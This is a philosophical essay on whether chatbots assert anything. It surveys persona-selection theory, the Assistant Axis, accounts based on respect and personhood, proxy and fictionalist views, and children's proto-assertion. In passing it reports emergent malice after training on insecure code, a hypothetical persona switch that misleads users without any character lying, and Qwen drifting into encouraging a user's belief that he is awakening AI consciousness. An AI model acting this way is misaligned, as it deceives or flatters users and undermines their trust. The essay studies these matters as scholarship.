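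The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks a conversation has no lasting speaker, because only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect one step to the next. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the model also carries forward its processing of earlier words. By their count, when Llama 3 70B predicts the token after the 101st, it draws on 64,000 links to earlier positions, each carrying 128 numbers. They think this favours the virtual instance over the thread, because a new model that takes over a conversation receives only the text.

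This is a good reply to Birch about a single sitting. If the user reopens the conversation tomorrow, the same model can recompute those links from the transcript, so she can resume with much the same interlocutor. But none of this requires post-training. A base model that writes BOT's lines also carries information forward, so if the lasting speaker is a thread, a chat-formatted prompt is enough to produce one. To connect the speaker with training, we need something that lasts across conversations, and the obvious candidate is the character.

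### How training might select a character

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes a theory of where that character comes from. To predict a story about two colleagues who want the same job, a model has to track what each of them wants and knows. Pretraining therefore teaches the model to simulate many characters, real and fictional. Post-training then selects one of them, the Assistant, and refines its traits. When people use a chatbot, they are mainly dealing with this character.

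The theory predicts that training a model on an example will make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that response. This would explain why models trained to write insecure code sometimes go on to express a wish to harm people, since somebody who secretly sabotages code may well be malicious. The wider effect disappears when the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, as the theory predicts if writing the code on request doesn't suggest malice.

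Marks and colleagues cite another case, in which training a model to use archaic bird names led it to state that the United States has 38 states. A nineteenth-century speaker could have said this truthfully. The training examples didn't mention the number of states, but they changed what sort of person seemed to be speaking, and the model's answer changed too. This fits the theory well and is hard to reconcile with the view that a model has one body of factual beliefs that it reports in different voices.

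Some of the evidence comes from the models' internal activity. Researchers who studied GPT-4o found a pattern of activity that strongly controlled the malicious behaviour of its badly trained versions. It also appeared when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text, so the bad training seems to have strengthened an existing kind of character. Marks and colleagues warn that patterns left over from pretraining may be easier to recognise than new ones, which would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

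### A falsehood that no character tells

Marks and colleagues leave open whether the character accounts for everything an assistant does. At one extreme, the model is like an alien actor that has its own goals and wears the Assistant as a mask. (People in the field call this a "shoggoth".) At the other, the model is like an operating system that runs the character and has no goals. In between, a simple mechanism might switch between characters in a way that serves a goal none of them has.

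They illustrate this last possibility with two imagined characters. Alice knows about events up to 2025, and Bob only about events up to 2020. Suppose developers train the model to answer questions well but to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play an Alice who lies about the Olympics, or it could play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case neither character lies, because Bob doesn't know who won.

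If the speaker is the character, Bob's "I don't know" is a sincere and true assertion. But the user got a good answer about 2025 from the same chatbot a moment ago, so she'll feel deceived, with some justification. Her complaint is against the thread or the whole system, since that is what produced both answers. We can't avoid this by calling Alice and Bob one character with a gap in its memory, because the gap appears only when the question comes up. The example is hypothetical, but it shows that a character's honest statement can still be misleading if the speaker is the system.

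### Could the roleplay end?

Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a shorter account of the theory, calls a model's enactment of the Assistant before post-training "pure roleplay", which suggests that the enactment is something more afterwards. But the same text says that post-training refines the character without fundamentally changing its nature, and that the Assistant remains an enacted persona. If the character was only a role before post-training, we need an explanation of how refining it could make it anything else.

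*Role-playing vs Self-modelling*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Chalmers as writing, "Claude doesn't role-play the assistant, it realizes the assistant." Jack Lindsey, one of the theory's proposers, replied by asking about a model that writes a transcript in which John F. Kennedy says he was born in 1917. It would be odd to say that this model realises Kennedy, and Lindsey sees a good deal of evidence that models treat the Assistant and other characters alike.

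The post argues that the Assistant character describes the system that produces it better than a Kennedy character does. Kennedy could telephone his wife or sign a cheque, but a model playing him will soon encounter evidence that it can't. The Assistant expects users, files and a Python interpreter, and it usually has them. The post speculates that it would be hard to train a model extensively on coding tasks and still have it represent itself as a 1960s president, though nobody seems to have tried.

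An accurate self-description matters for some sentences. "I was born in 1917" is false of any language model, while "I can run this program" may be true of one. But an accurate self-description doesn't seem to matter for a claim about Canberra. A man who believes that he is Jesus can still tell his neighbour that it's raining, and the neighbour would have good reason to believe him. Such a description also doesn't require post-training, because a developer can put one in a base model's prompt.

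A role can also become a person's own through habit. A new teacher may begin by copying a colleague she admires, but after ten years the manner is hers. She keeps it up without being asked, and it affects what she does outside the classroom. Marks and colleagues report a roughly similar result in a language model. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a *user* who was about to toss a coin to choose the model's next task. Heads meant working out a probability with dice, which the model tends to prefer, and tails meant planning to poison a city's water supply. The model continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the test, it favoured the outcome the Assistant would prefer, while its base model typically gave each outcome about 50%.

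So post-training can carry some of the Assistant's preferences into text that isn't in the Assistant's voice, but it doesn't always do so. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without any chat formatting, the model treated the request as part of a data file and wrote more of the file. Preferences also aren't commitments, since a model that skews a coin toss towards a task it prefers hasn't vouched for any claim. The coin-toss result is therefore better evidence that the model has a lasting character than that it asserts anything.

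Murray Shanahan and his colleagues originally held that a dialogue agent is "role play all the way down", so its roleplay can never turn into anything else. Berger and Dung recount an example from Shanahan and his colleagues in which someone instructs an agent to sell cars for more than they are worth, and the model's weights store the true values. On this view, the character deceives the buyer, but the model doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

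An actor in ordinary roleplay has opinions that she sets aside. But if nobody stands behind a language model's role, nobody is setting opinions aside, and saying that the model only pretends to assert is as misleading as saying that it asserts. Berger and Dung report that Summerfield and colleagues deny for this reason that language models can pretend at all. The role-play view therefore needs a separate argument that the character can't be the speaker. Shanahan has himself become less deflationary. In 2024 he suggested that intentional terms may best describe some dialogue agents, and *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) examines whether any conception of consciousness could fit such agents.

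### The Assistant Axis

We can also look for the character inside the models. Anthropic describes a study of three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers prompted each one to play 275 characters, such as an editor, a jester and a ghost, and recorded its internal activity as it answered questions. They then averaged the activity for each character. If $h_A$ is the average for the Assistant and $\bar{h}$ the average for the other characters, the "Assistant Axis" is the direction

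$$a = h_A - \bar{h}$$

This direction lay close to the one along which the characters differed most, with consultants and analysts at the Assistant's end and ghosts and hermits at the other. When the researchers pushed the models' activity away from the Assistant's end, some models gave themselves new names and claimed years of professional experience, so the axis affects which character the model plays.

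The researchers then extracted the axis from the base versions of some of these models and found it very similar. In the base models, it was already associated with therapists, consultants and coaches. This counts against the claim that post-training creates the speaker from nothing. Marks and colleagues also cite a study in which fewer than 1% of the features examined were specific to the post-trained model. These features often concern refusals, questions about the model's emotions or, more relevant to assertion, responses to false information.

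Before post-training, the base model already has a direction that represents how Assistant-like a character is, but that direction is not itself a speaker. Post-training makes the model start at the Assistant end by default. If assertion needs a lasting character, it depends on this default rather than on the direction alone.

The default isn't very stable, though. In thousands of simulated conversations, the three models stayed near the Assistant's end while they helped with code, but drifted away when users talked about emotional troubles or pressed them about their nature. In one conversation, a simulated user became convinced that he was awakening the AI's consciousness. Qwen hedged at first but later encouraged him. When the researchers kept Qwen's activity within the normal range for the Assistant, it continued to hedge. Anthropic's description of the models as "only loosely tethered"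 to the Assistant seems fair, although newer models may be more stable.

Drift is a problem for the argument from lasting commitments. A person who changes her mind can usually say what changed it, but if the user asks Qwen which of its two views it stands by, the answer will depend on where the conversation has left it on the axis. That is a reason to doubt that both statements are the character's own, but it isn't decisive, because people also sometimes give in to flattery or insistence and can't explain why afterwards.

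### Bards, volleyballs and pirates

In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) argue that characters like the Assistant plausibly have minds of their own. They rely on Daniel Dennett's idea of a "real pattern". On this view, a thing has beliefs and desires if we can predict its behaviour more efficiently by attributing them to it than by using any description of its physical parts or design.

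We can predict what a character in a game will do from what it wants without giving it a mind of its own. In Keeling and Street's example, Roberta plays a Ruthless Queen who despises bards, and Callum predicts the Queen's next outburst from what the Queen wants. Roberta's own mind explains everything the Queen does, as well as what happens when Roberta steps out of the game to argue about the rules. Keeling and Street think that a chatbot's character has no such mind behind it, because several models may produce its lines, and a model's behaviour outside chats, such as continuing a data file, doesn't look like the work of a mind.

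They also deny that the user simply imagines the character. In the film *Cast Away*, a stranded man called Chuck befriends a volleyball he names Wilson. If Chuck's brother joined him and they guessed separately what Wilson was thinking, they would have no reason to agree, because the ball never does anything that could prove either of them wrong. But two users who disagree about whether a chatbot will refuse a request can test this by making the request.

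The volleyball comparison works well against the claim that users make everything up. The rest of the case is less secure because it assumes Dennett's account of belief, which Keeling and Street adopt without defending, and that nothing like Roberta stands behind the Assistant. *Fictionalism about Personas* accepts that talk of characters is useful for prediction but still treats the characters as fictions.

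Even if the case succeeds, it doesn't show that assertion begins with post-training. Keeling and Street hold that a character stored in the weights is only a potential mind, and becomes an actual one in conversation. They doubt that simply telling a model to be a pirate would be enough, since its replies may only be pirate clichés. But a long and detailed prompt could give a base model's character a rich psychology, and their argument wouldn't then rule out that the character has a mind.

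They say that a character can survive a change of model, as the Dread Pirate Roberts in *The Princess Bride* survives when one man hands the name to another. Gradual drift needn't end a character either, though a sudden jailbreak might replace it with a new one. This seems right about characters but less clear about commitments. Suppose one Roberts tells a captive that the ship will dock on Friday, and another man takes over before then. If the ship doesn't dock, the captive can complain to the new Roberts, and he can answer in character, but he never told her anything. We do hold a new minister to her predecessor's public statements, because the ministry made them and still exists. A chatbot's character would need comparable standing to inherit a commitment.

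### Amnesia and Dr Watson

A man with severe amnesia tells a nurse that his tea is cold. He will forget the conversation within ten minutes, but he has still asserted that the tea is cold. A dying witness who names her attacker has also asserted something, though she won't be alive tomorrow to be questioned. So assertion doesn't require the speaker to be available later to answer for what they said.

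A defender of the condition can reply that the witness would have answered for her claim if she had lived, and that the man is still the same person even though he forgets. The first reply weakens the condition enough for a thread to meet it, since a deleted thread would also have gone on answering if the user had kept it. The second relies on the man's living body, which no chatbot has, rather than on a stable persona. If he also woke up each morning convinced that he was somebody new, his remark about the tea would still be an assertion. He needs to last only long enough to respond to "Are you sure?", and most threads last that long.

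The first-person voice seems even less necessary. The teacher doesn't use the word "I" when she tells her class about Canberra. Chatbots use it constantly, but Beckmann and Butlin note Shanahan's suggestion that a chatbot's "I" may refer to different things in different contexts.

A stable persona isn't sufficient either. Dr Watson narrates most of the Sherlock Holmes stories in the first person, and his character hardly changes over forty years of publication. But he asserts nothing to the reader. His war wound is in his shoulder in one novel and his leg in the next, and readers who notice this blame Conan Doyle for being careless rather than accuse Watson of lying.

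Unlike Watson, a chatbot can answer its readers, but answering them in a stable first-person voice isn't enough for assertion. A museum guide who plays an eighteenth-century miller every summer also answers visitors in the first person, and he gives the same answers each year. When he says that he was born in 1760, he isn't asserting it. When he says that the mill opened in 1790, he probably is, because the museum offers visitors that date as history. The character is equally stable in both sentences, but the guide and the museum would vouch for only the second.

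A stable persona does help direct distrust at the right speaker. Suppose a chatbot gets the date of the mill wrong and the user trusts it less in her next conversation. On Chalmers's view, she is then penalising a thread that never spoke to her about the mill. If the speaker is instead the character, she is penalising the one that made the mistake. A theory of assertion based on sanctionability therefore has a reason to prefer the character to the thread, provided that the character has something to lose.

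## Could a fully trained chatbot still assert nothing?

Suppose a chatbot has been through every stage of training and has a stable persona. A user asks when the village mill opened, and it correctly replies that the mill opened in 1790. Several philosophers think it still hasn't asserted anything. If they're right, even all five candidate triggers together don't turn output into assertion, because the chatbot lacks something that none of them supplies.

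### Respect for the hearer

Almotahari, in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, argues that what is missing is a kind of respect. The argument runs as follows:

1. A cooperative speaker must have "discursive respect" for the hearer.
2. Present-day language models can't have discursive respect.
3. So they can't speak cooperatively.
4. To assert something, a speaker must be able to pass on knowledge in the way that fully successful assertions do.
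5. Passing on knowledge in that way requires the ability to speak cooperatively.
6. So present-day language models can't assert anything.

A speaker has discursive respect for her hearer if she is disposed to give his goal in the conversation proper weight when she decides what to say, and to act accordingly. This respect limits what she may say to him, unlike admiration for, say, a stamp collector's expertise, which need not affect any of her decisions. If he wants to know when the mill opened, she'll try to give him an answer that is true, relevant and clear. Grice described cooperative speakers in much the same way, so cooperation plausibly requires this kind of respect.

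The link between cooperation and assertion rests on how people learn things from each other when all goes well. For example, a hearer learns the date from a speaker because she cared about getting it right for him. If he finds out that she didn't care, her word no longer gives him a reason to believe it, though he may have other evidence that she's reliable. Liars fit this account because asserting requires only the *ability* to cooperate, which liars use to seem trustworthy. On this account, people can still gain knowledge from a chatbot, but in the way they gain it from a clock or an animal's reliable signal.

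Almotahari defends the remaining claim, that language models can't have discursive respect, indirectly. When two people work together and one shows the other this kind of respect, fairness requires the other to return it. If you ask a lost stranger at a station whether she needs help, then wish her luck and leave as soon as she starts to explain, you have treated her badly. But you owe a chatbot nothing when you close the browser tab halfway through its reply. If it had discursive respect for you, you would owe it the same in return, so it must not have any. Some people feel they should be polite to chatbots, but Almotahari compares them to players who feel uneasy about hurting a virtual dog, although they know it isn't real.

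This appeal to reciprocity is the part of the argument most open to doubt. Almotahari defines the attitude as giving weight to what the user wants to know. The closed tab suggests that we can't wrong a chatbot, but it doesn't show that the chatbot lacks this attitude. Almotahari would answer that a disposition we aren't obliged to return can't play the same role as human respect. But the role of respect in the argument is to explain how hearers gain knowledge, and a speaker's vulnerability to rudeness doesn't seem to help explain that. A museum volunteer might take great care over visitors' questions and be unable to be hurt by rudeness. If he tells you when the mill opened, you learn it in the same way as you would from a more sensitive colleague.

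Almotahari reserves the word "assertion" for speech that passes on knowledge as part of a joint inquiry, and accepts that very young children assert things only in a looser, everyday sense. So even if the argument succeeds, chatbots might still assert things in that looser sense.

Almotahari's verdict would change if a chatbot became vulnerable to a certain kind of harm, but not if its answers improved. Discourtesy can make a person "feel small", and Almotahari suggests that we owe discursive respect only to creatures that we can harm in this way. If a chatbot could suffer that harm, the argument from reciprocity would count in favour of its being a cooperative speaker. Oddly, a developer could remove this obstacle to assertion by making a chatbot suffer when users leave a conversation, without changing any of its answers.

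### Agents and persons

Williams and Bayne cite Gubelmann among the philosophers who argue that chatbots can't assert because they can't form intentions. Gubelmann starts from the idea that speaking is a kind of action and that acting means pursuing a goal. If a tortoise's tracks happened to give someone on the beach good advice, the tortoise, like the ants that spell out a sentence, wouldn't have told him anything, because it wasn't trying to help. A chatbot gives good advice far more often, but on this view it isn't trying to help either.

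The argument draws on Kant's distinction between organisms, which maintain themselves, and mechanisms, which have no goals of their own. An artificial speaker then looks like a contradiction, because a mechanism can't speak and an organism wouldn't be artificial in Kant's sense. But Gubelmann allows that training may be a small first step towards a non-biological organism, since parts of a network develop specialised functions that no engineer assigned to them.

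A chatbot's reply differs in an important way from the tracks in the tortoise comparison, because it depends on the question. The tracks would have been the same if the person on the beach had had another problem. This doesn't establish an intention, since a search engine's results also depend on the question. Williams and Bayne cite somewhat better evidence from research that found internal states in language models that seem to represent tasks, such as naming a country's capital. Researchers could start or interrupt a task by altering these states, so the states may guide the model's output somewhat as intentions guide ours. However, the task usually comes from the user, and Gubelmann requires the system to have its own goals. A system that maintained itself and set its own goals would qualify, but none of the five candidate triggers makes a chatbot do that.

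*LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* (2026) argues instead that language models can't learn or understand causal relations, that understanding other minds requires a causal theory, and that a model that doesn't understand other minds can't perform speech acts. Evidence that models understand causes would undermine the first step. The last step is also doubtful because it may set a standard that some human speakers don't meet. Leighton gives the example of a two-year-old who says "want" and points at a cookie. She communicates perfectly well without intending anyone to recognise her intentions.

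Schlangen (2025), in *Meaningful Interaction with Unreal Speakers?*, argues that language models don't assert, because assertion requires personhood and they aren't persons. A person who asserts something lets her hearers pass challenges back to her. If the user repeats the date of the mill and a neighbour asks how she knows, she can refer him to whoever told her. Schlangen thinks this works only if the source can face consequences, which requires an individual with reasons to care for itself. A chatbot isn't such an individual, because people maintain it and can restore it from a backup. He calls what it does assertion′, with a prime mark. Assertion′ can change what people believe, but it doesn't entitle them to rely on it as they could rely on a person's word.

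Schlangen also shows that the same premise can support a different conclusion. If assertion requires personhood and language models assert, then they are persons. Both arguments are valid, so we can't use the premise they share to choose between them. Most people are probably surer that chatbots aren't persons than that they assert, which favours the first argument, that chatbots don't assert. But someone who finds it obvious that a chatbot told her the date, and absurd that it's a person, has a reason to reject the shared premise. She might point out that companies make claims about their products without being people. Schlangen would answer that a company's legal personhood ultimately depends on the responsibility of natural persons, such as its chief executive.

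Schlangen considers several remedies and finds most of them inadequate. Users can stop using an unreliable model and developers can retrain it, but this provides accountability only in aggregate, and even accuracy above 95% comes with no guarantee for any particular answer. He also says that adding sources doesn't help, because the model's attributions are as unreliable as its claims. He seems to dismiss sources too quickly, since a user who opens the source and finds the date there can refer her neighbour to its author. He thinks a better imitation of a person wouldn't make a chatbot assert, but a system with its own reasons to avoid sanctions might. He claims only that his argument works on at least two of the main kinds of theory of assertion, those based on commitments and those based on constitutive rules.

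### Assertion by proxy

Even if the chatbot asserts nothing, somebody else may be asserting something through it. Williams and Bayne trace this idea to Nickel (2013), who describes a father sending his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour. The daughter speaks, but the request is her father's. On a proxy account, the chatbot is like the daughter, and a company or user is like the father. This would explain why conversations with chatbots seem to contain real assertions, without requiring the chatbot to have beliefs or anything to lose.

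The account works best when an organisation endorses the output in advance. Green and Michel (2022) discuss a police department that uses an AI system to issue traffic fines. A driver who receives a fine has good reason to treat it as coming from the department. Williams and Bayne object that most conversations with general-purpose chatbots have no such principal. Nobody at the company knows that a user has asked about the mill, and people there may have no view about when it opened. The user can't be the principal either, because she wants to know the answer.

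Williams and Bayne also use Butlin and Viebahn's two kinds of spokesman to object to the proxy account. If a chatbot is like the spokesman who reads out a statement, it's no more of a speaker than a talking clock, though Arora's (2024) version of the account does count a talking clock as a proxy. If it's like the spokesman who is free to interpret, it needs the understanding and accountability that the account was meant to do without. A defender could accept the comparison with a clock, since the account is about who vouches for the words and not how clever the device is, but would find it harder to answer the objection that a chatbot has no principal to speak for.

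A company could solve that problem by taking responsibility for everything its chatbot tells people. But it could do this without changing the model, and it could do the same for a base model with a chat-formatted prompt. On a proxy account, then, whether there is an assertion depends on what people have agreed to take responsibility for, however the model was trained.

### Who owes the user an apology?

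Löhr argues in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* that a company can't take on all the responsibility for a chatbot's words. The worry goes back to a 2004 example from Matthias. An elevator that learns from the traffic in its building leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer couldn't predict or control what the elevator had learned, so it's unclear whether anyone is responsible.

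Löhr imagines a future assistant called Alexa 2.0, which keeps learning from its owner after she buys it. If she orders chocolate through it and receives socks, Amazon owes her an apology. But if it wrongly tells her that the sun is shining, Löhr thinks Amazon isn't to blame, because it sold her a device that needs time to learn and makes mistakes. But when an assertion is false, a particular speaker normally owes something to a particular hearer. Here Amazon doesn't owe it and Alexa doesn't seem able to, which leaves no clear speaker responsible.

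This gap is why Löhr wants to broaden the notion of responsibility to include chbots, since the alternative is to accept that we have no language for what they do. That alternative isn't as bad as it sounds, because people already say that a clock says noon without holding the clock responsible if it's slow. The gap also appears only if Alexa performed a speech act. If it didn't, the owner just has an unreliable device. The case for not holding Amazon responsible is also doubtful, since a newspaper that warned readers that its reporters were still learning would still owe them corrections.

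Löhr attributes much of the problem to learning after the sale. If an assistant stopped learning once it was sold, the gap would presumably be smaller, because the company would have more control over the assistant. This would make the proxy account more plausible, but it wouldn't make the assistant itself any more of a speaker.

### A game of make-believe

Mallory's *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (2023) offers an account on which nobody need be asserting anything. Users play a game of make-believe in which the chatbot is a character who tells them things, and its outputs have meaning only within the game. Mallory's main example is ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s that played a psychotherapist by repeating people's remarks and asking questions about them. Its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, was startled when his secretary, who had watched him work on it for months, asked him to leave the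 room while she used it. He took this as a sign that such a program could easily cause delusions. Mallory replies that if she had believed it was a new kind of intelligent being, she would probably have worried about switching it off at night. Mallory thinks it more likely that she was absorbed in it, as people are at the theatre, and wanted some privacy.

We can also learn about the real world through make-believe. If someone says the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot, we imagine Italy as a boot and learn where Crotone is. Mallory thinks a pocket calculator works similarly. It doesn't know any arithmetic, but we treat the marks on its screen as answers, and we learn from them because they reliably match the correct results. On this view, "Siri says the film is on at 8pm" is literally false, but people can still learn from it when to arrive.

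Williams and Bayne object that, under fictionalism, a chatbot differs from a calculator only in being a better prop for the game. They think chatbots are closer to human speakers in substance as well as in appearance. Mallory could agree that the two machines have very different abilities and still deny that a chatbot's abilities amount to speech. So the objection is only as strong as the evidence that those abilities include part of what assertion requires.

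A more serious difficulty is that people usually stop pretending when something important is at stake. Children pretending that the floor is lava will run across it if the house catches fire. But a patient who asks a chatbot whether she can take two medicines together may act on the answer without first dropping any pretence. Mallory could reply that people also act on what maps show. That seems true, but then the map's reliability explains their behaviour, and it's unclear what make-believe adds to the explanation.

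Mallory applies the theory only to chatbots that existed in 2023. The theory wouldn't cover a system that had intentions, followed linguistic conventions and had the right causal connections to the world, or one that we had other compelling reasons to regard as a speaker. Some newer systems can search for information and act on it. This might provide some of the causal connections, but it wouldn't by itself give them an intention to communicate.

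### Are the theories too human?

All these accounts start from human speakers and find something missing in the chatbot. Williams and Bayne report that Cappelen and Dever, in their 2021 book *Making AI Intelligible*, suggested that current theories of assertion are probably "parochial" and "too anthropocentric". Cappelen and Dever predicted that theorists who set aside the merely human features of communication would find a notion of assertion that fits machine-learning systems.

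This argument has some merit. Suppose people had based their theory of payment on coins. They might have concluded that a payment requires an object to change hands, and that a bank transfer only simulates a payment. We count the transfer as a payment because it settles the debt. It is also doubtful that humans meet some of the conditions philosophers have placed on assertion. Williams and Bayne note that ordinary adults may not meet the demands of accounts like Grice's, because they often rely on cruder ways of tracking what other people think.

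Williams and Bayne reply that Cappelen and Dever neither develop a wider theory of assertion nor show that it would be better than the existing ones. To justify such a theory, they would need to explain what assertion is for. If it's for informing people, a chatbot's answer about the mill serves that purpose. If it's also for giving people someone to hold responsible for the information, the chatbot's answer serves only part of the purpose. A wider theory wouldn't require any change in chatbots, but it would have to explain whether a base model, or even a calculator, asserts too.

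Leighton proposes a compromise that distinguishes responding to norms from owning them. A chatbot responds to norms when it corrects itself after a challenge. It would own them only if it treated its claims as commitments for which people could hold it to account. Leighton thinks chatbots already take part in linguistic practice because they respond to norms, though they don't own them. *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models* (2026), which draws on the work of Jürgen Habermas, is stricter. It denies that chatbots are proper communicative agents, because they adapt to what users type without reflecting on their own norms. Leighton's distinction seems right, but it doesn't settle whether responding to norms is enough for assertion. If ownership is necessary, a system can't assert anything until it treats its claims as its own commitments.

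### Do the words mean anything?

Whether a chatbot's words mean anything at all is a separate dispute. Leighton reports that Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) consider the outputs of language models literally meaningless. If they're right, a chatbot can't assert that the mill opened in 1790, because its words don't mean that. But even if its words do have meaning, it doesn't follow that the chatbot asserts anything, since the pupil who reads from a worksheet produces a meaningful sentence without asserting it.

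Critics who deny that language models' outputs have meaning usually point to something the models lack, such as communicative intentions or the right causal links to the world, so a system that had these might change their minds. Leighton replies that maps and inscriptions don't have intentions either, yet we can check whether they're correct and draw conclusions from them. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, also think the outputs are meaningful but reject attempts to make theories of language less human. They argue that a proper theory of human language already covers current chatbots, so chatbots don't need to change for their words to have meaning. They also argue that even people sometimes produce language that departs from what they have in mind. For example, a teacher thinking of Canberra may say "Sydney" by mistake, and her sentence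 is then about Sydney.

Almotahari also doubts that language models understand the sentences they produce. To understand what winning is in chess, a player must know how to use the idea to guide her play, since players normally try to win. Almotahari argues, following Dummett, that understanding truth similarly requires knowing how to guide one's assertions towards it, and doubts that a system without discursive respect could know how to do this. This doubt depends on the same appeal to reciprocity as the main argument. The chess comparison is also weaker than it looks, because a spectator can know exactly what it takes to win without caring who does.

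## Does assertion arrive gradually or at a threshold?

Most philosophers who deny that chatbots assert name a condition that chatbots fail to meet, such as respect for the hearer or a reason of their own to avoid sanctions. But a chatbot might meet such a condition partly, or meet some conditions and not others. Whether it would then partly assert, or not assert at all, depends on whether assertion can come in degrees.

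### Half a bet

*Artificial Speech and Its Authors* (Nickel, 2013) argues that programs that compose their own messages are "speech actants to a substantial degree". A speech actant is, roughly, a source of meaningful messages that usually responds to evidence and could in principle be insincere. *What Might Machines Mean?* (Green and Michel, 2022) objects that this leaves open whether the programs perform speech acts. It doubts that anything can be partly a speech act, because promising, asserting, appointing and betting are "qualitative rather than quantitative notions".

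Betting fits this description well. If two friends bet ten pounds on a match, the loser owes ten pounds, and if they only talked about betting, nobody owes anything. They can't half-bet and have the loser owe five. A committee can't half-appoint a treasurer either. But betting and appointing are all-or-nothing largely because rules or agreements settle what follows from them. Green and Michel themselves hold that assertion doesn't depend on special conventions of the kind that let a priest marry a couple. So assertion may lack what makes the other acts on their list all-or-nothing.

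Their traffic-fine example has two versions, which show how hard it would be to find the threshold for assertion. The simpler system, Traffic I, photographs speeding cars and posts fines to the drivers. They doubt that it asserts anything, because it lacks the mental representations needed to have objectives. In the other version, RobotCops patrol the road, question drivers and choose between a warning and a fine of up to 20 euros. A RobotCop does assert, on the police department's behalf, partly because it has enough "internal complexity and perceptual competence" to justify crediting it with concepts.

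Suppose engineers turn Traffic I into a RobotCop through a hundred small upgrades. If assertion is all-or-nothing, it seems that one of those upgrades changed a machine that prints letters into one that asserts, though no engineer could say which.

### Learning to walk

Williams and Bayne think children give us a reason to reject this picture. An infant who takes a few hesitant steps isn't fully a walker, but she can do more than crawl, so we might call her a "proto-walker". Speech seems to develop the same way. When a toddler is asked what she did today, she says "zoo!", and her father, who knows the family's plans, works out that she went to the zoo. She seems to be doing much the same thing as her older brother when he says "We went to the zoo". But it is doubtful that she fully understands what she says, thinks about what her father believes, or follows any rule about when to say it.

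Williams and Bayne conclude that children pass through a stage of proto-assertion, in which they have the features of assertion only in part. A proto-asserter isn't a special kind of asserter, just as toddling isn't a special kind of walking. Their reason is that the features of assertion come in degrees. For example, a toddler who says "dino!" at the right picture may still have a very confused idea of what a dinosaur is. An opponent can still reply that every child crosses a sharp line at some moment and that we just can't tell when, which Williams and Bayne don't refute.

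They then argue that the main objections to chatbot assertion show only that chatbots have the features of assertion in part. One of these features is understanding. A chatbot has never seen anything red, but someone blind from birth can partly understand "red" through its connections with other words, and words like "infinity" and "gene" depend much less on the senses. Many leading systems also process images and sound.

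The case for partial belief rests on two points. First, belief may not be all-or-nothing even in people. It is hard to say, for example, whether a man who deceives himself about his drinking believes it is nothing to worry about. Second, some internal states of language models do part of what beliefs do. Williams and Bayne cite Marks and Tegmark, who found truth directions like those Du and colleagues studied and used them to make two Llama models treat false statements as true.

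Chatbots did worst on mind-reading, the ability to work out what other people believe and want. The studies Williams and Bayne cite, mostly from 2023 and 2024, found this ability brittle at best. Williams and Bayne reply that children under three arguably lack the full ability too, so proto-assertion can't require it. It may require only some sensitivity to what the hearer knows and needs to know.

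On norms, they think chatbots come much closer to adult speakers than toddlers do. A chatbot's behaviour mostly conforms to the norms of assertion, which suggests that its algorithms at least implicitly encode them. Moon's finding that small models ignored a stated confidence threshold is a reason for caution, since a model can conform to a norm without following it.

The review makes a good case that chatbots have these features in part, but it is less clear that this brings them nearer to asserting. The comparison with walking is persuasive partly because we expect the infant to be walking properly in a few months. If an injured adult could take three steps and would never manage a fourth, we'd be more inclined to say that she can barely walk than that she is on her way to walking. A chatbot's abilities may likewise never develop into the full set. Williams and Bayne can answer that their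 definition mentions only a speaker's present features. They also stress that chatbots and toddlers have different strengths, and don't claim that chatbots are closer than toddlers to full assertion.

### Whose mistake was it?

Rakoczy and Tomasello (2009), in *Done wrong or said wrong?*, tested whether young children know who is at fault when words and the world don't match. The speaker is at fault if they describe an action wrongly, but the actor is at fault if they agree to follow an instruction and then do something else. A child who notices only the mismatch can't tell these cases apart.

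The experiment involved 24 two-year-olds and 24 three-year-olds at German daycare centres. Each child watched two hand puppets, a cow and an elephant, in separate rooms of a cardboard house. In three trials, one puppet described the other's action wrongly. For example, the elephant said the cow was cooking the carrot when she was cooking an egg. In the other three, one puppet did not follow the other's instruction, for example by feeding a toy monkey after being told to feed the pig. The researchers recorded whether the children protested without being asked, and at which puppet.

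| Age and type of trial | Trials with protest at the speaker | Trials with protest at the actor |
|---|---|---|
| Three, wrong description | 47% | 15% |
| Three, instruction not followed | 3% | 60% |
| Two, wrong description | 13% | 10% |
| Two, instruction not followed | 0% | 25% |

The three-year-olds clearly directed their protests at the right puppet in both cases. The two-year-olds did so for instructions, but after a wrong description they protested at the speaker only slightly more often than at the actor, and not significantly so. However, they protested at the speaker significantly more often after a wrong description than after an instruction that the actor ignored. So the evidence that two-year-olds grasp the difference between descriptions and instructions depends on which comparison we make. They also protested little overall, and Rakoczy and Tomasello note that correcting a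 puppet takes some social confidence.

Other studies suggest that this understanding arrives piece by piece. Rakoczy and Tomasello describe earlier work in which 16-month-olds looked longer at a speaker who called an object by the wrong name. (Williams and Bayne cite the 2009 paper for children's "rudimentary grasp" of the norms of assertion, but the phrase there describes this earlier work.) *Young Children Understand the Normative Implications of Future-Directed Speech Acts* found that by age four, children can also distinguish a failed prediction, which is the speaker's mistake, from an instruction that someone failed to follow. In *Preschoolers Understand the Moral Dimension of Factual Claims*, children judged a false and harmful claim more severely when the speaker had meant to cause the harm.

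None of this rules out a sudden change in each child. The 2009 experiment compared different children at two ages, and if every child acquired the distinction suddenly but at a different age, the group's average would still rise gradually. The experiment also measured how children judge somebody else's claims. A child could assert things before she could say what is wrong with a puppet's assertion, and the "zoo!" example suggests that many children at least begin to assert before then.

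### Degrees of what?

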